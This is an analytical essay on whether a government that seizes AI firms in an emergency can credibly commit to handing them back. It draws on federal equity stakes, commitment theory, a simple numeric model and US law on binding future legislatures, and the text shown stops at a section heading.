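# Whether a government can credibly commit in advance to giving up control of AI firms

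## What it would mean for a government to give up control of an AI firm

Governments sometimes take over private companies in a war or a financial crisis and promise to hand them back afterwards. The United States did this in the 2008 crisis, when it acquired about 92 percent of the insurer AIG and 60 percent of General Motors. It sold its last shares in both within about five years, as Patterson and Mallaby recount in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. American politicians and company heads now talk openly about public ownership of the firms that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that took over such a firm in an emergency might well promise to give up control later. That promise would matter even before an emergency, because the people who fund these firms, work for them or vote on emergency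 powers have to guess whether a takeover would ever end.

### Control and its parts

Control is the power to direct what an AI firm builds, releases or sells. The most familiar way to get it is to own shares, though a small holding gives little control by itself. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a 10 percent stake brings a claim to a tenth of a company's profits and assets and, depending on the terms, perhaps some say in its decisions. Shares usually carry votes to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A government with seats on the board takes part in those decisions directly. It can also hold a golden share, which carries vetoes over company decisions but has little or no economic value. The United States took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of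 letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

A government can also direct a company it doesn't own any part of. The Defense Production Act, passed at the start of the Korean War, lets the president compel companies to prioritize making certain goods. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes. In June 2026 federal officials went further and forced a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

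A government can also control an AI firm through its models and the hardware they need. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A government that holds the weights, or decides which firms get chips and data centers, has much of the control no matter who owns the shares. For this reason The Cairo Review treats nationalization as the far end of a continuum. It expects Washington to start with reporting and testing, then move to official permission for some releases, and then to classified development and priority claims on hardware. A formal takeover would follow only if all this failed, or after a crisis.

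Exit means that the government hands control back to private owners. Control has several parts, and a government can give up some while keeping others. For example, it can sell all its shares but keep a veto, or give up the veto but continue to issue orders. Model weights are harder to hand back than a steel mill, which only one party can run at a time, because the government and the firm can both hold a copy. A government that says it has deleted its copy will find this hard to prove.

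Re-entry means that a government takes control of a firm again after an exit. As long as emergency laws remain in force, a government that has sold all its shares can retake control by issuing an order, without buying any back.

### Leaving, leaving by a date, and staying out

Talk of a "temporary" takeover runs together three promises that a government can make or break separately.

A government can promise to leave an AI firm at some point, but such a promise may mean little. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a bill by Representative Warren Davidson, would let federal agencies buy up to 15 percent of a company and require them to sell "as soon as commercially feasible", taking national security into consideration. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) points out that the officials who hold the shares would also decide what national security requires, so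 they could hold them indefinitely. They could keep finding that the time to sell had not yet come, and would never have to admit to breaking the promise.

The government can promise to give up control by a set date. Outsiders can check this promise by seeing whether the government still holds the shares on that date. Officials may still miss the date, and Congress may still move it, but they would have to do so publicly.

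A government can also promise not to retake control of the firm. Otherwise, it could sell its last share on the agreed date and take the firm over again a month later without breaking either of the other two promises. This promise may matter most to a prospective buyer, who is paying to own the firm in the years after the sale.

### The American portfolio in late 2026

No American AI lab is government-owned, but in under two years the federal government has become a shareholder in many other companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) put the number at 40 companies on November 19 and described the stakes as "bids for control, without an exit strategy". *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a tracker last updated on November 13, counts deals, and some companies have more than one. It lists 48 announced deals, mostly by the Departments of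 Commerce and Defense, worth a total of $30.3 billion, up from 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in July.

Nobody manages these holdings as a whole. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no consolidated ledger and only one agency with clear legal authority to own shares, the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad. No single official is responsible for selling the shares, and no general law sets when they must be sold. Congress has spent more effort on how the government acquires stakes than on how it sells them. A draft defense bill that Reason (2026) described in June would let the Pentagon buy stakes in companies, but would cap the investments at $500 million and bar it from taking more than half of any business.

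The largest and best documented stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. The government covered the $8.9 billion price with money it had already committed to Intel. About $5.7 billion was grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make secure chips for the Pentagon. According to Roytburg, the stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026.

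On paper, the deal gives the government a large stake in Intel but very little control. The Commerce Department has no board seat and no special right to information. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, Commerce must vote as Intel's board recommends. The main exceptions are votes that would harm the company's relationship with the government or its duties under the deal. Commerce also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares later at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent.

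In practice, the government may not hold strictly to the written terms. Mallaby, citing a New York Times story, says on the podcast that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and pressed them to consider Intel when they needed chips. The government also regulates Intel while owning part of it, and CSIS says the two roles could conflict, for example over export controls.

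Commerce's deal with Intel includes few exit terms. Commerce could not sell anything for a year after the deal closed on August 27, 2025 (Intel, 2025). Since late August 2026, it has been free to sell the shares it holds, but only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks places the shares with many buyers. The warrants expire after five years, but nothing in the published terms ever obliges Commerce to sell its shares.

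The deal includes an escrow, in which a third party holds property and must release it when stated conditions are met. At closing, 158.7 million of the shares went into escrow, and they pass to Commerce as Intel receives its Secure Enclave payments. If the payments stop short, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and the other half lapse. The two sides thus specified in some detail how the government would acquire shares, but wrote no matching arrangement for it to give them up.

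Even a date in the contract might not have bound the government. In the same filing, Intel warned investors that the Commerce Department could amend the terms on its own to comply with later federal law, that no other agency or branch had promised to leave the deal alone, and that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain".

A government that wants to keep its stake may have the support of some private shareholders. The chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, which holds Intel shares, told Fortune (2026) that the government's investment had turned the stock around, and wondered what would happen if someone took that investment away.

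### From chipmakers to AI labs

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund. That morning David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until recently, had attacked Sanders's proposal, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

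Four weeks later, an offer came from the industry. OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. The stake would be worth more than $40 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. The Decoder (2026) adds that the plan calls for every leading American developer to put 5 percent of its shares into a common fund. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. The talks were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress. It would also need the other companies to join, and Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of doing so. As of July, the White House had published no details of any such stake, according to the Congressional Research Service.

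A 5 percent stake would not let the government direct OpenAI, but it would change the government's motives. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would then have a financial interest in the decision. The reported terms include no provision for the government to give up the stake, and one would be odd, because a fund that exists to pay citizens a dividend from AI is supposed to last.

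### Nationalize them, or sell everything

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should turn them into public agencies. They think the companies may never earn a lasting profit, because training a model costs a great deal, the model is out of date within months, and Chinese and open-source rivals give similar ones away. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or power utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payout.

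A market collapse would trigger this takeover, but the case for it would still hold after the market recovered. Schneier and Sanders want AI to be a lasting public good, and a sale back to private owners would undo the reform. They therefore give no exit terms, so a government that followed their plan would not break a promise by keeping control.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, wanted the opposite and introduced S. 4798, the INVEST Act, on June 16, 2026. He argued that nothing currently requires the government to sell its stakes once they have served their purpose. The U.S. Senate's *Investing in National Values, Economy, Strategy, and Tomorrow Act* (2026) would require each federal agency to sell its stakes in private companies within eight years of enactment, with the money going to pay down the national debt. His office's *Husted leads push to protect taxpayer investments and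 reduce national debt* (2026) presents the bill as a guard against future administrations that might use the shares to push companies around.

The bill covers warrants, golden shares and any other instrument that carries board seats or vetoes, so an agency could not sell its ordinary shares and keep the veto. It does not cover orders under emergency law or copies of model weights, and it sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. It also lets an agency buy back in, because any stake bought after enactment gets its own eight-year limit. An agency could sell in the eighth year, buy again the next day and legally hold the new stake until the sixteenth. Of the deals and proposals described here, this is the only one that sets a date by which the government must be out, and none includes a commitment to stay out.

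Senator Jon Husted's bill on federal equity stakes in private companies has poor prospects. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *A bill to require that Federal Government equity stakes in private companies*, lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Husted then lost his seat to the Democrat Sherrod Brown on November 3, as Stevenson reported in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027, so another senator would have to reintroduce the bill.

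### The question and three devices

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose too much by breaking it. The question is whether a government that took control of an AI firm in an emergency could make its promise to leave credible, even though a later government, or the same one in a new emergency, might want to stay or return. Three devices might help. With escrowed shares, a third party holds the owners' shares during the takeover and must return them when stated conditions are met. An independent trust, outside the ordinary chain of command, holds or votes the government's shares under written duties. Automatic expiry, also called a sunset clause, ends a power or a holding on a set date unless someone acts to renew it.

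## Why a government may break a promise it meant to keep

A government that takes control of an AI firm may sincerely promise to give it back, then prefer to keep control when the exit date arrives. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. Economists and political scientists developed the theory for taxes, central banks and public debt, so it applies to AI firms only by analogy.

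### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used patents as one of their examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, however, the monopoly only raises its price, so a government that considered only what was best from then on would cancel the patent. Inventors can foresee this, so if governments decided that way, few people would pay for research in the hope of a patent, and the public would go without the inventions.

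Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in this example shares an agreed goal with the public and knows what its actions will do, so the problem doesn't come from greed or stupidity. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why people complain about a despot, but the surprise was that the problem remains even in a society of identical households. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize that Kydland and Prescott shared (2004) described the problem as fundamental to many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates.

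Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done. A consistent policy can still be a bad one, because the government chooses it without considering how people's expectations of that choice affected their earlier decisions. The loss depends on how strongly people react to those expectations and how much their reactions affect everyone's welfare. If either effect is zero, the government loses nothing by deciding as it goes along.

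A promised exit is likely to affect what investors and owners do before the exit date. If they expect to get their company back, investors have a reason to keep funding it, and owners have a reason to hand over model weights and passwords without resisting. By the exit date they have already done these things, and the government won't undo them by keeping control. If it considers only the future, it will count what control is still worth and leave out what the promise achieved.

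Even before an emergency begins, investors can foresee that a government may break its promise. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott suspected that firms were already holding back from developing new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Some politicians wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued correctly that this could not change past decisions. But the tax would lead companies to expect more like it, which would reduce future supply. Similarly, an AI firm that expects a permanent takeover might build its next data center abroad or hide its best model from officials.

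Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow simple rules, so that everyone could see when a government broke one. They suggested that Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years, and that institutions could make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception does little harm to a rule about the money supply in an ordinary year, but it would greatly weaken a promise to give up control of AI firms, because the government would be most tempted to break that promise in a new emergency.

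### Wanting to leave and having to leave

*Institutions and Credible Commitment*, by the economic historian Douglass North, explains two kinds of credible promise that the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished in 1991. A promise has motivational credibility if the people who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if they will have to keep it, because someone will force them or has taken away their power to do anything else. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, however much he wanted to.

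A government will least want to give up an AI firm whose models prove most powerful, so motivational credibility is weakest where the promise matters most. If the firm instead loses billions of dollars a year, or its best engineers keep leaving, the government might well want to be rid of it, and would need no special device to make its promise to exit credible. But nobody can know at the time of the takeover how the firm will turn out.

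Imperative credibility requires someone who can hold the government to its promise. An escrow agent or a trustee might do this, but only if the government cannot simply order them to release it from that promise. The theoretical solution, which North calls "more or less trivial," is that people keep agreements when they gain more by keeping them than by breaking them. He complains that game theorists do not explain how to create those conditions, so he turns to history for an explanation.

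### How the English Crown became able to borrow

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how the English government, which at first could not make a believable promise, later became able to. The early Stuart kings raised money through forced loans, which lenders made under threat. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders had to wait until 1628 for repayment. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

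A king who will want to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast explain why this was not enough. Wars had become very expensive, and a king who lost one could lose his throne. With his survival at stake, he cared much less about loans he might need in ten years than about money he could keep now. A government that thinks the nation's safety depends on an AI lab would be in a similar position, and would care less than usual about its reputation with investors.

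After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could not change the terms of its loans without the consent of Parliament, which represented the people with wealth to lend. The Crown also lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king could not decide every year whether to pay. From 1694 the Bank of England managed the government's loans, and it would have had to stop payments at once if the government had stopped paying interest. The Crown also faced the threat of removal, since Parliament's side had by then dethroned two kings.

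The English government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14 percent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders must have come to see the government as much safer, since it could borrow far more at falling rates.

The economic historians Sussman and Yafeh dispute this in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (2006). They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests shared causes. Britain paid no less interest than European states with weaker property protection. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms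 in the short run.

The criticism gives more reason to doubt that institutions work quickly than to doubt that they work at all. The sudden growth of the debt still needs explaining, although Britain owed less per person than Holland until about 1780. But four decades is far too long to wait for results with an AI firm. If a takeover lasts three or four years, a new escrow or trust will have to convince investors before it has a record of its own.

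Under the English reforms, lenders were safe partly because their own representatives could veto a default. The owners of an AI lab have no such veto, and might be few and unpopular. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe: North and Weingast revisited* argues that whether adding bodies with a veto improves credibility depends on how partisan interests divide a society. If the president's party also controls Congress, for example, a rule that requires Congress to approve a longer takeover may not give the owners much protection.

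Parliament did not bind itself either. North and Weingast acknowledge that the designers of the new system worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. The social theorist Jon Elster came to a similar view of constitutions in general. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Ulysses a standard image of self-binding, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he doubted that the image fits constitutions, because the people who write them are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. A society also has no outside party that could hold it to its commitments, as Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast.

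If Elster is right, an administration might be willing to set a legal exit date that falls in its successor's term. It would get credit for the promise, and the next administration would have to give up control. That makes the law easier to pass but gives investors less reason to believe it, since the new president can say somebody else made the promise.

### The value of staying and the cost of breaking a promise

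On the exit date, the government compares the value of staying in control, b, with what it would lose by breaking its word, c. Those losses might include votes, investment in other firms, and any damages that a court awards. The government gives up control only if b is no more than c, so a commitment device would have to lower b or raise c.

Let b be 2 in calm times and 10 in a crisis, and let the chance of a crisis on the exit date be 0.3. If c is 5, the government stays only in a crisis, so it keeps its promise with probability 0.7. An owner who would get 100 if the firm comes back and 20 otherwise would value the claim at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

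| Cost of breaking the promise (c) | In calm times (b = 2) | In a crisis (b = 10) | Chance of exit | Value of the owner's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays | Stays | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | Leaves | Stays | 0.7 | 76 |
| 9 | Leaves | Stays | 0.7 | 76 |
| 10 | Leaves | Leaves | 1 | 100 |

Raising c from 5 to 9 makes no difference to the owner, because the government would still leave in calm times and stay in a crisis. A device that makes a breach somewhat more embarrassing may therefore add nothing. A good record can mislead for the same reason, since a government that has left several firms on time in calm years has shown only that its c is at least 2.

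The penalty for breaking a promise may also shrink in a crisis. Much of it lies in the future, when investors will not trust the government. If a government under threat gives the future half its usual weight, a c of 10 counts as only 5, and the government keeps control of the firms after all. North and Weingast make this point about kings at war.

### What it costs to make exit certain

Raising c to 10 makes the exit certain, but it also forces the government out when it should stay. Suppose that on the exit date spies are trying to steal a model's weights, and the government's security team is halfway through moving them to a safer system. Or suppose officials have found that the newest model helps people make biological weapons, and the private owners want to release it anyway. In either case, the promise would require the government to hand the firm back before the danger had passed.

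In the example, a government that leaves in a crisis gives up something worth 10. The chance of this is 0.3, so the expected loss is 3. The government itself would lose only half as much by raising c from 5 to 10, because with c at 5 it would have stayed and lost 5. But if that 5 is a payment to the owners, leaving doesn't save it for the public as a whole, which loses the full 3.

This assumes that b measures a benefit to the public, but it may instead measure the value of control to the officials who have it. They might like to decide what a model tells millions of voters, or to give contracts to their friends. If most of the 10 comes from benefits like these, the public would lose little if the government were forced out, and might gain a great deal. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether officials are staying for the public's benefit or their own, since the evidence of danger may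 be secret and officials have a strong incentive to say that they are staying for safety.

Much of the rise in the owner's claim from 76 to 100 is wealth that moves from the government to the owner. The public gains only if the greater certainty leads people to invest more or cooperate more readily before the exit date. If investors would have put in the same money at 76, the public has accepted an expected loss of 3 without getting anything in return.

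A government cannot undo some mistaken exits. If the owners publish the model weights a week after regaining control, no later order can retrieve every copy. A government that stays a month too long can still leave the next month, though by then control may have made it stronger and less willing to go. The government could reduce the danger by giving up its shares but keeping its emergency power to issue orders. A forced exit would then do the public less harm, but the owner would also get back less than the 100 in the example.

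A government that foresees these costs may promise very little. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the cost of breaking a commitment as a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones. For an AI firm, the government could write an exit clause as vague as the "commercially feasible" one in the DPA Modernization Act.

A government may also be reluctant to commit because, as *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules* notes, it can still do so later. Both this option to wait and greater uncertainty favor keeping whichever regime is already in place. In the first weeks of an AI emergency, a government with no exit rule would therefore tend to put off adopting one. This is a reason to write the rule beforehand, when the government knows less about the particular crisis but has less to fear from binding itself.

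### A promise with a costly way out

A government can make a promise that is hard, but not impossible, to break. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed this kind of promise for central banks. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker does too little to help when the economy suffers a large shock. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overriding, so the banker acts independently. In an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, who knows this, gives way before being overridden.

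The same idea can improve the exit promise. Suppose the crises in the example are of two kinds: ordinary ones, with a probability of 0.25 and a b of 10, and grave ones, with a probability of 0.05 and a b of 30. If c is 15, the government stays only in a grave crisis, and the owner's claim is worth 96. To make exit certain, c would have to rise to 30, which would add only 4 to the claim and force the government out when control was worth most.

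A way out that carries a penalty works well if b is high because the danger is high, but if b is high because an election is near, the government will accept the penalty and keep control for a bad reason. Like Lohmann's banker, trustees who expect the government to override them might quietly agree to a delay. Nobody outside would see a broken promise, so a lack of open conflict is weak evidence that the government kept its word.

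In the later *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) asks what makes a promise hard to break. Politicians can abolish an institution as easily as they created it, unless something stands in their way. Sometimes the obstacle is physical, as when a general burns a bridge so that the army cannot retreat. More often it is what she calls an audience cost, meaning that people are watching and will punish a breach. She compares a couple who discuss marriage in a restaurant with a couple who say yes in front of a priest and their relatives. The second couple will find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding.

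Voters and specialists punish different broken promises. Voters notice when a government devalues the currency or fires a central banker, but Lohmann thinks they can tell only a few situations apart and cannot coordinate on a complicated response. Specialists follow the details and can excuse a breach that circumstances justify. A fixed date for the government to leave an AI firm suits voters, because anyone can see whether it has left. Specialists would have to judge whether a security threat justifies three more months, and many of them will lack access to the secret evidence.

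A government that promises to give up control on a fixed date, with no exceptions, raises the penalty for every breach, including justified ones. Adding exceptions gives it more freedom in a real emergency but also gives officials more excuses to keep control. If the public is frightened enough to forgive any breach, the penalty for breaking the promise will fall just as the benefit of breaking it rises.

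### When a simple limit is the best rule

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003; final version 2006) studies how much freedom people should leave themselves if they expect both temptation and new information. Its main model is of a person who saves too little, but the paper also applies the model to governments. Citizens want the government to spend more when the need is greater. Only the government can see how great the need is, and it always wants to spend more than the citizens would.

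Under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is a simple spending cap, with the government free to choose any amount up to it. When the need is very serious, a biased government will want to spend more than citizens would want even in the worst possible case. No information it might have could justify spending that much, so citizens gain nothing by allowing it.

For a takeover, the cap could limit months of control instead of spending, which would make it an exit date. Suppose that the severity of emergencies is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the government always acts as if the true severity were 25 percent higher. By the paper's formula, the cap should then be the length of control that citizens would want at a severity of 1.25, the average for emergencies above 1, where the cap takes effect. In the milder half of emergencies, the government leaves before the date on its own,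 though somewhat later than citizens would like. In the worst quarter, it has to leave earlier than citizens would like. Citizens accept that even the best possible date is sometimes wrong because they cannot tell a grave emergency from an exaggerated one.

A simple cap is the best rule only if more severe needs do not become rare too quickly below the point where the cap takes effect. With the bias in this example, the likelihood of a given severity may fall by at most about 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in severity. If it falls faster, citizens can do better with a more complicated rule, such as one that forbids some intermediate amounts. The smaller the government's bias, the easier the condition is to meet. For an AI takeover, nobody has the data to check the condition, because there have been no such emergencies.

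Ambrus and Egorov later corrected part of the paper in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best rule can include "money burning", or deliberately wasting resources, and that the waste can fall on the most extreme cases. This brings back the option of a way out that carries a penalty. A government might be allowed to keep control past the promised date in the gravest emergencies, but only if it accepts a penalty that it would not accept in milder ones, such as a public renewal vote that it could lose.

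Emergencies also tend to last. Amador and colleagues extended their result to several periods, but only for needs that arise independently in each period. Halac and Yared studied governments whose shocks persist, which is closer to an AI crisis. If a model is still dangerous on the exit date, the government will have known for months that it would want to keep control, and will have had time to prepare an excuse.

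Amador and colleagues assume in their model that once citizens rule out an option, it stays ruled out. All these rules depend on that assumption, but a legislature that sets an exit date can usually pass another law to move it. The date then restrains the government only to the extent that the second law is hard to pass.

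## How far the law lets one government bind the next

In Britain and the United States, a legislature can move an exit date set by an earlier one because of a legal rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. If the rule had no exceptions, a Congress that took over an AI firm in 2027 could make no binding promise about 2031. The most important exception covers contracts. American courts often make the government pay for breaking a contract, though they seldom make it do what it promised.

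### The rule against binding successors

The rule grew out of the British doctrine that Parliament is sovereign. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that Parliament "acknowledges no superior upon earth". An earlier Parliament would be its superior if the earlier one's laws could bind it. Justice David Souter recounts this history in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a Supreme Court case about a law that broke earlier promises to savings banks.

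American judges adopted the rule early. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", at least for general laws. Similarly, in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi outlaw lotteries a year after it had chartered a company to run them. The Court held that a legislature cannot bargain away its police power, the general power to protect the public's health, safety and welfare.

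A promise to give up an AI lab is more like the lottery charter than an order for office furniture. A government that promises to leave on a fixed date, and to stay out afterwards, gives up a way of protecting the public before anyone knows what the danger will be. If voters then elected a new Congress to deal with a new crisis, a binding promise would still leave the most important decision to the politicians they had just voted out.

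An earlier Congress cannot even dictate the words that a later one must use. Under an 1871 law, a new statute that lowers a criminal penalty does not apply to earlier crimes unless it expressly says so. In 2010, Congress lowered the minimum sentences for crack cocaine offenses without expressly addressing earlier crimes. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court nevertheless applied the lower minimums to people who had committed their crimes before the new law but were sentenced after it. The Court explained that a later Congress may repeal or modify an earlier statute, or exempt a new statute from it, and may do so by implication. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, agreed that a requirement of express words has no force.

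Suppose an exit law provides that no later act may extend federal control of an AI firm unless it mentions the exit law by name. Two years later, Congress passes an emergency act that lets the president keep "any AI system needed for national defense" and doesn't mention the exit law. A court could well read the second act as overriding the first. The clause would still have some use, because the Court in *Dorsey* treated the 1871 law as a background principle and looked for clear signs that Congress wanted to depart from it. An owner might therefore win if the later act were vague.

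The rule protects later Congresses but not presidents. A president who wants to keep control of an AI firm past a date set by statute has to find authority in another law or get Congress to pass a new one.

### The case for letting Congress bind itself

Congress could make an exit date much more believable if it could entrench the date, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote of each house to extend a takeover. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) challenges the rule that forbids this. Blackstone's reasoning that a legislature has no superior does not fit the United States very well, since Congress, unlike Parliament, is subject to the Constitution. Souter acknowledges this difference in *Winstar*. Sovereignty can also be an argument for entrenchment, because a legislature that can never make a lasting promise lacks a power that every private company has.

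*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes a trade-off. Entrenched law is more predictable, so people can rely on it, but it frustrates democratic majorities. A promise to give up control of AI firms needs that reliance, but entrenching the promise might frustrate a majority that wants to keep a dangerous model out of private hands.

*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) replies to Posner and Vermeule. Other defenders of the rule against entrenchment have argued from the Constitution's text, history and structure that its original meaning prohibits entrenched statutes. One difficulty with entrenchment is that a smaller majority could bind a larger one. If 51 senators could pass a law that took 67 to change, then 66 senators in a later year could not undo it. The Constitution is also harder to change than an ordinary statute, but it was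 harder to adopt.

The courts have not moved toward Posner and Vermeule's position. *Dorsey* came ten years after their essay, and justices on both sides of the case repeated the rule that one Congress cannot bind a later one. Congress could still propose a constitutional amendment setting an exit date, but that would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states, which makes it impractical in an emergency.

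Governments do bind their successors in other ways. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a two-thirds rule, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians change the circumstances to make their choices hard for a later majority to reverse. For example, politicians can redraw electoral districts, admit new states, restrict who may vote, or move a decision to judges, an agency or an international body. Levinson and Sachs doubt that there is a good reason to police formal entrenchment but not functional entrenchment.

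For an AI firm, functional entrenchment might be as simple as selling the government's shares to pension funds and millions of small investors. A later Congress could legally take the firm back, but doing so would anger many voters. But a government can also use entrenchment to keep control. It could move the firm's researchers into a national laboratory, or build its model into so many military systems that the military would not agree to a sale. It could do this at any time while it controlled the firm, and the owners could do little to stop it.

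### Why contracts are different

Marshall accepted the rule and limited it in the same case. One Georgia legislature had granted land, and a later one tried to rescind the grants. Marshall agreed that Georgia could repeal its general laws, but held that it could not undo grants already made under them. The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and he applied it to contracts the state itself had made.

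The Contract Clause does not apply to the federal government, but the Supreme Court has long held that the federal government can create rights that later Congresses must respect. Justice Souter acknowledges in *Winstar* that the extent of this power "remains somewhat obscure". Alexander Hamilton stated the idea strongly in 1795, when he told the Senate that a government that makes a contract "exchanges the character of legislator for that of a moral agent".

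An exit clause in a contract with the owners therefore has a legal footing that an exit date in a statute lacks. *Winstar* best shows how much protection such a clause gives. In that case, Congress broke promises that federal regulators had made in a crisis.

### The promise to the savings banks

The promises concerned savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money as mortgages. By around 1980 many of them were earning low fixed rates on old mortgages but had to pay depositors much higher rates. About 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. A federal agency insured the deposits, but it had far too little money to close every insolvent thrift and pay the depositors. In 1985 regulators estimated that this would cost $15.8 billion, while the insurance fund had $4.55 billion.

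The regulators instead persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. They had little cash, so they offered favorable accounting. In 1981 Glendale, a profitable thrift worth $277 million, considered a merger with a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. The merger would have left Glendale insolvent by about $460 million. The regulators agreed that Glendale could record the Florida thrift's shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it toward its legally required capital, and write it off over 40 years. Without the deal, the insurer would have needed about $1.8 billion to liquidate the Florida thrift and recovered only about $1 billion.

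Two groups of investors made similar deals, Winstar in 1984 with a 35-year write-off period and Statesman in 1988 with a 25-year one. For all three, the promise was worth having only if it lasted for decades.

In 1989 Congress passed a law to clean up the thrift industry. It required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of their assets without counting goodwill, apart from a temporary allowance that ended by 1995. Regulators seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts because they no longer met the requirements. Glendale avoided seizure by raising a large amount of private capital. Members of Congress knew they were breaking agreements. One opponent complained of "changing the rules in the middle of the game", and Representative Dan Rostenkowski, who supported the bill, replied that the contracts were not "written in stone".

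In the early 1980s the regulators needed the investors' cooperation. By 1989 the failing thrifts had new owners, and the favorable accounting looked like a danger to the insurance fund. This is time inconsistency much as Kydland and Prescott described it. Congress also had a respectable public reason for the change. A government that refused to give up control of an AI firm would probably have one too.

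All three thrifts sued, and seven of the nine justices held that the government was liable for breach of contract. Souter, writing for four justices on most points, treated the regulators' promise as a kind of insurance. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a man who promises that it will rain tomorrow. The man cannot make it rain, but he can agree to pay if it doesn't. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree that the government would bear the loss if Congress did.

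On this reading, nobody had bound Congress. The 1989 law remained valid and applied to the three thrifts as it did to any others, and the thrifts asked for money rather than an exemption.

### Writing a promise that a court will enforce

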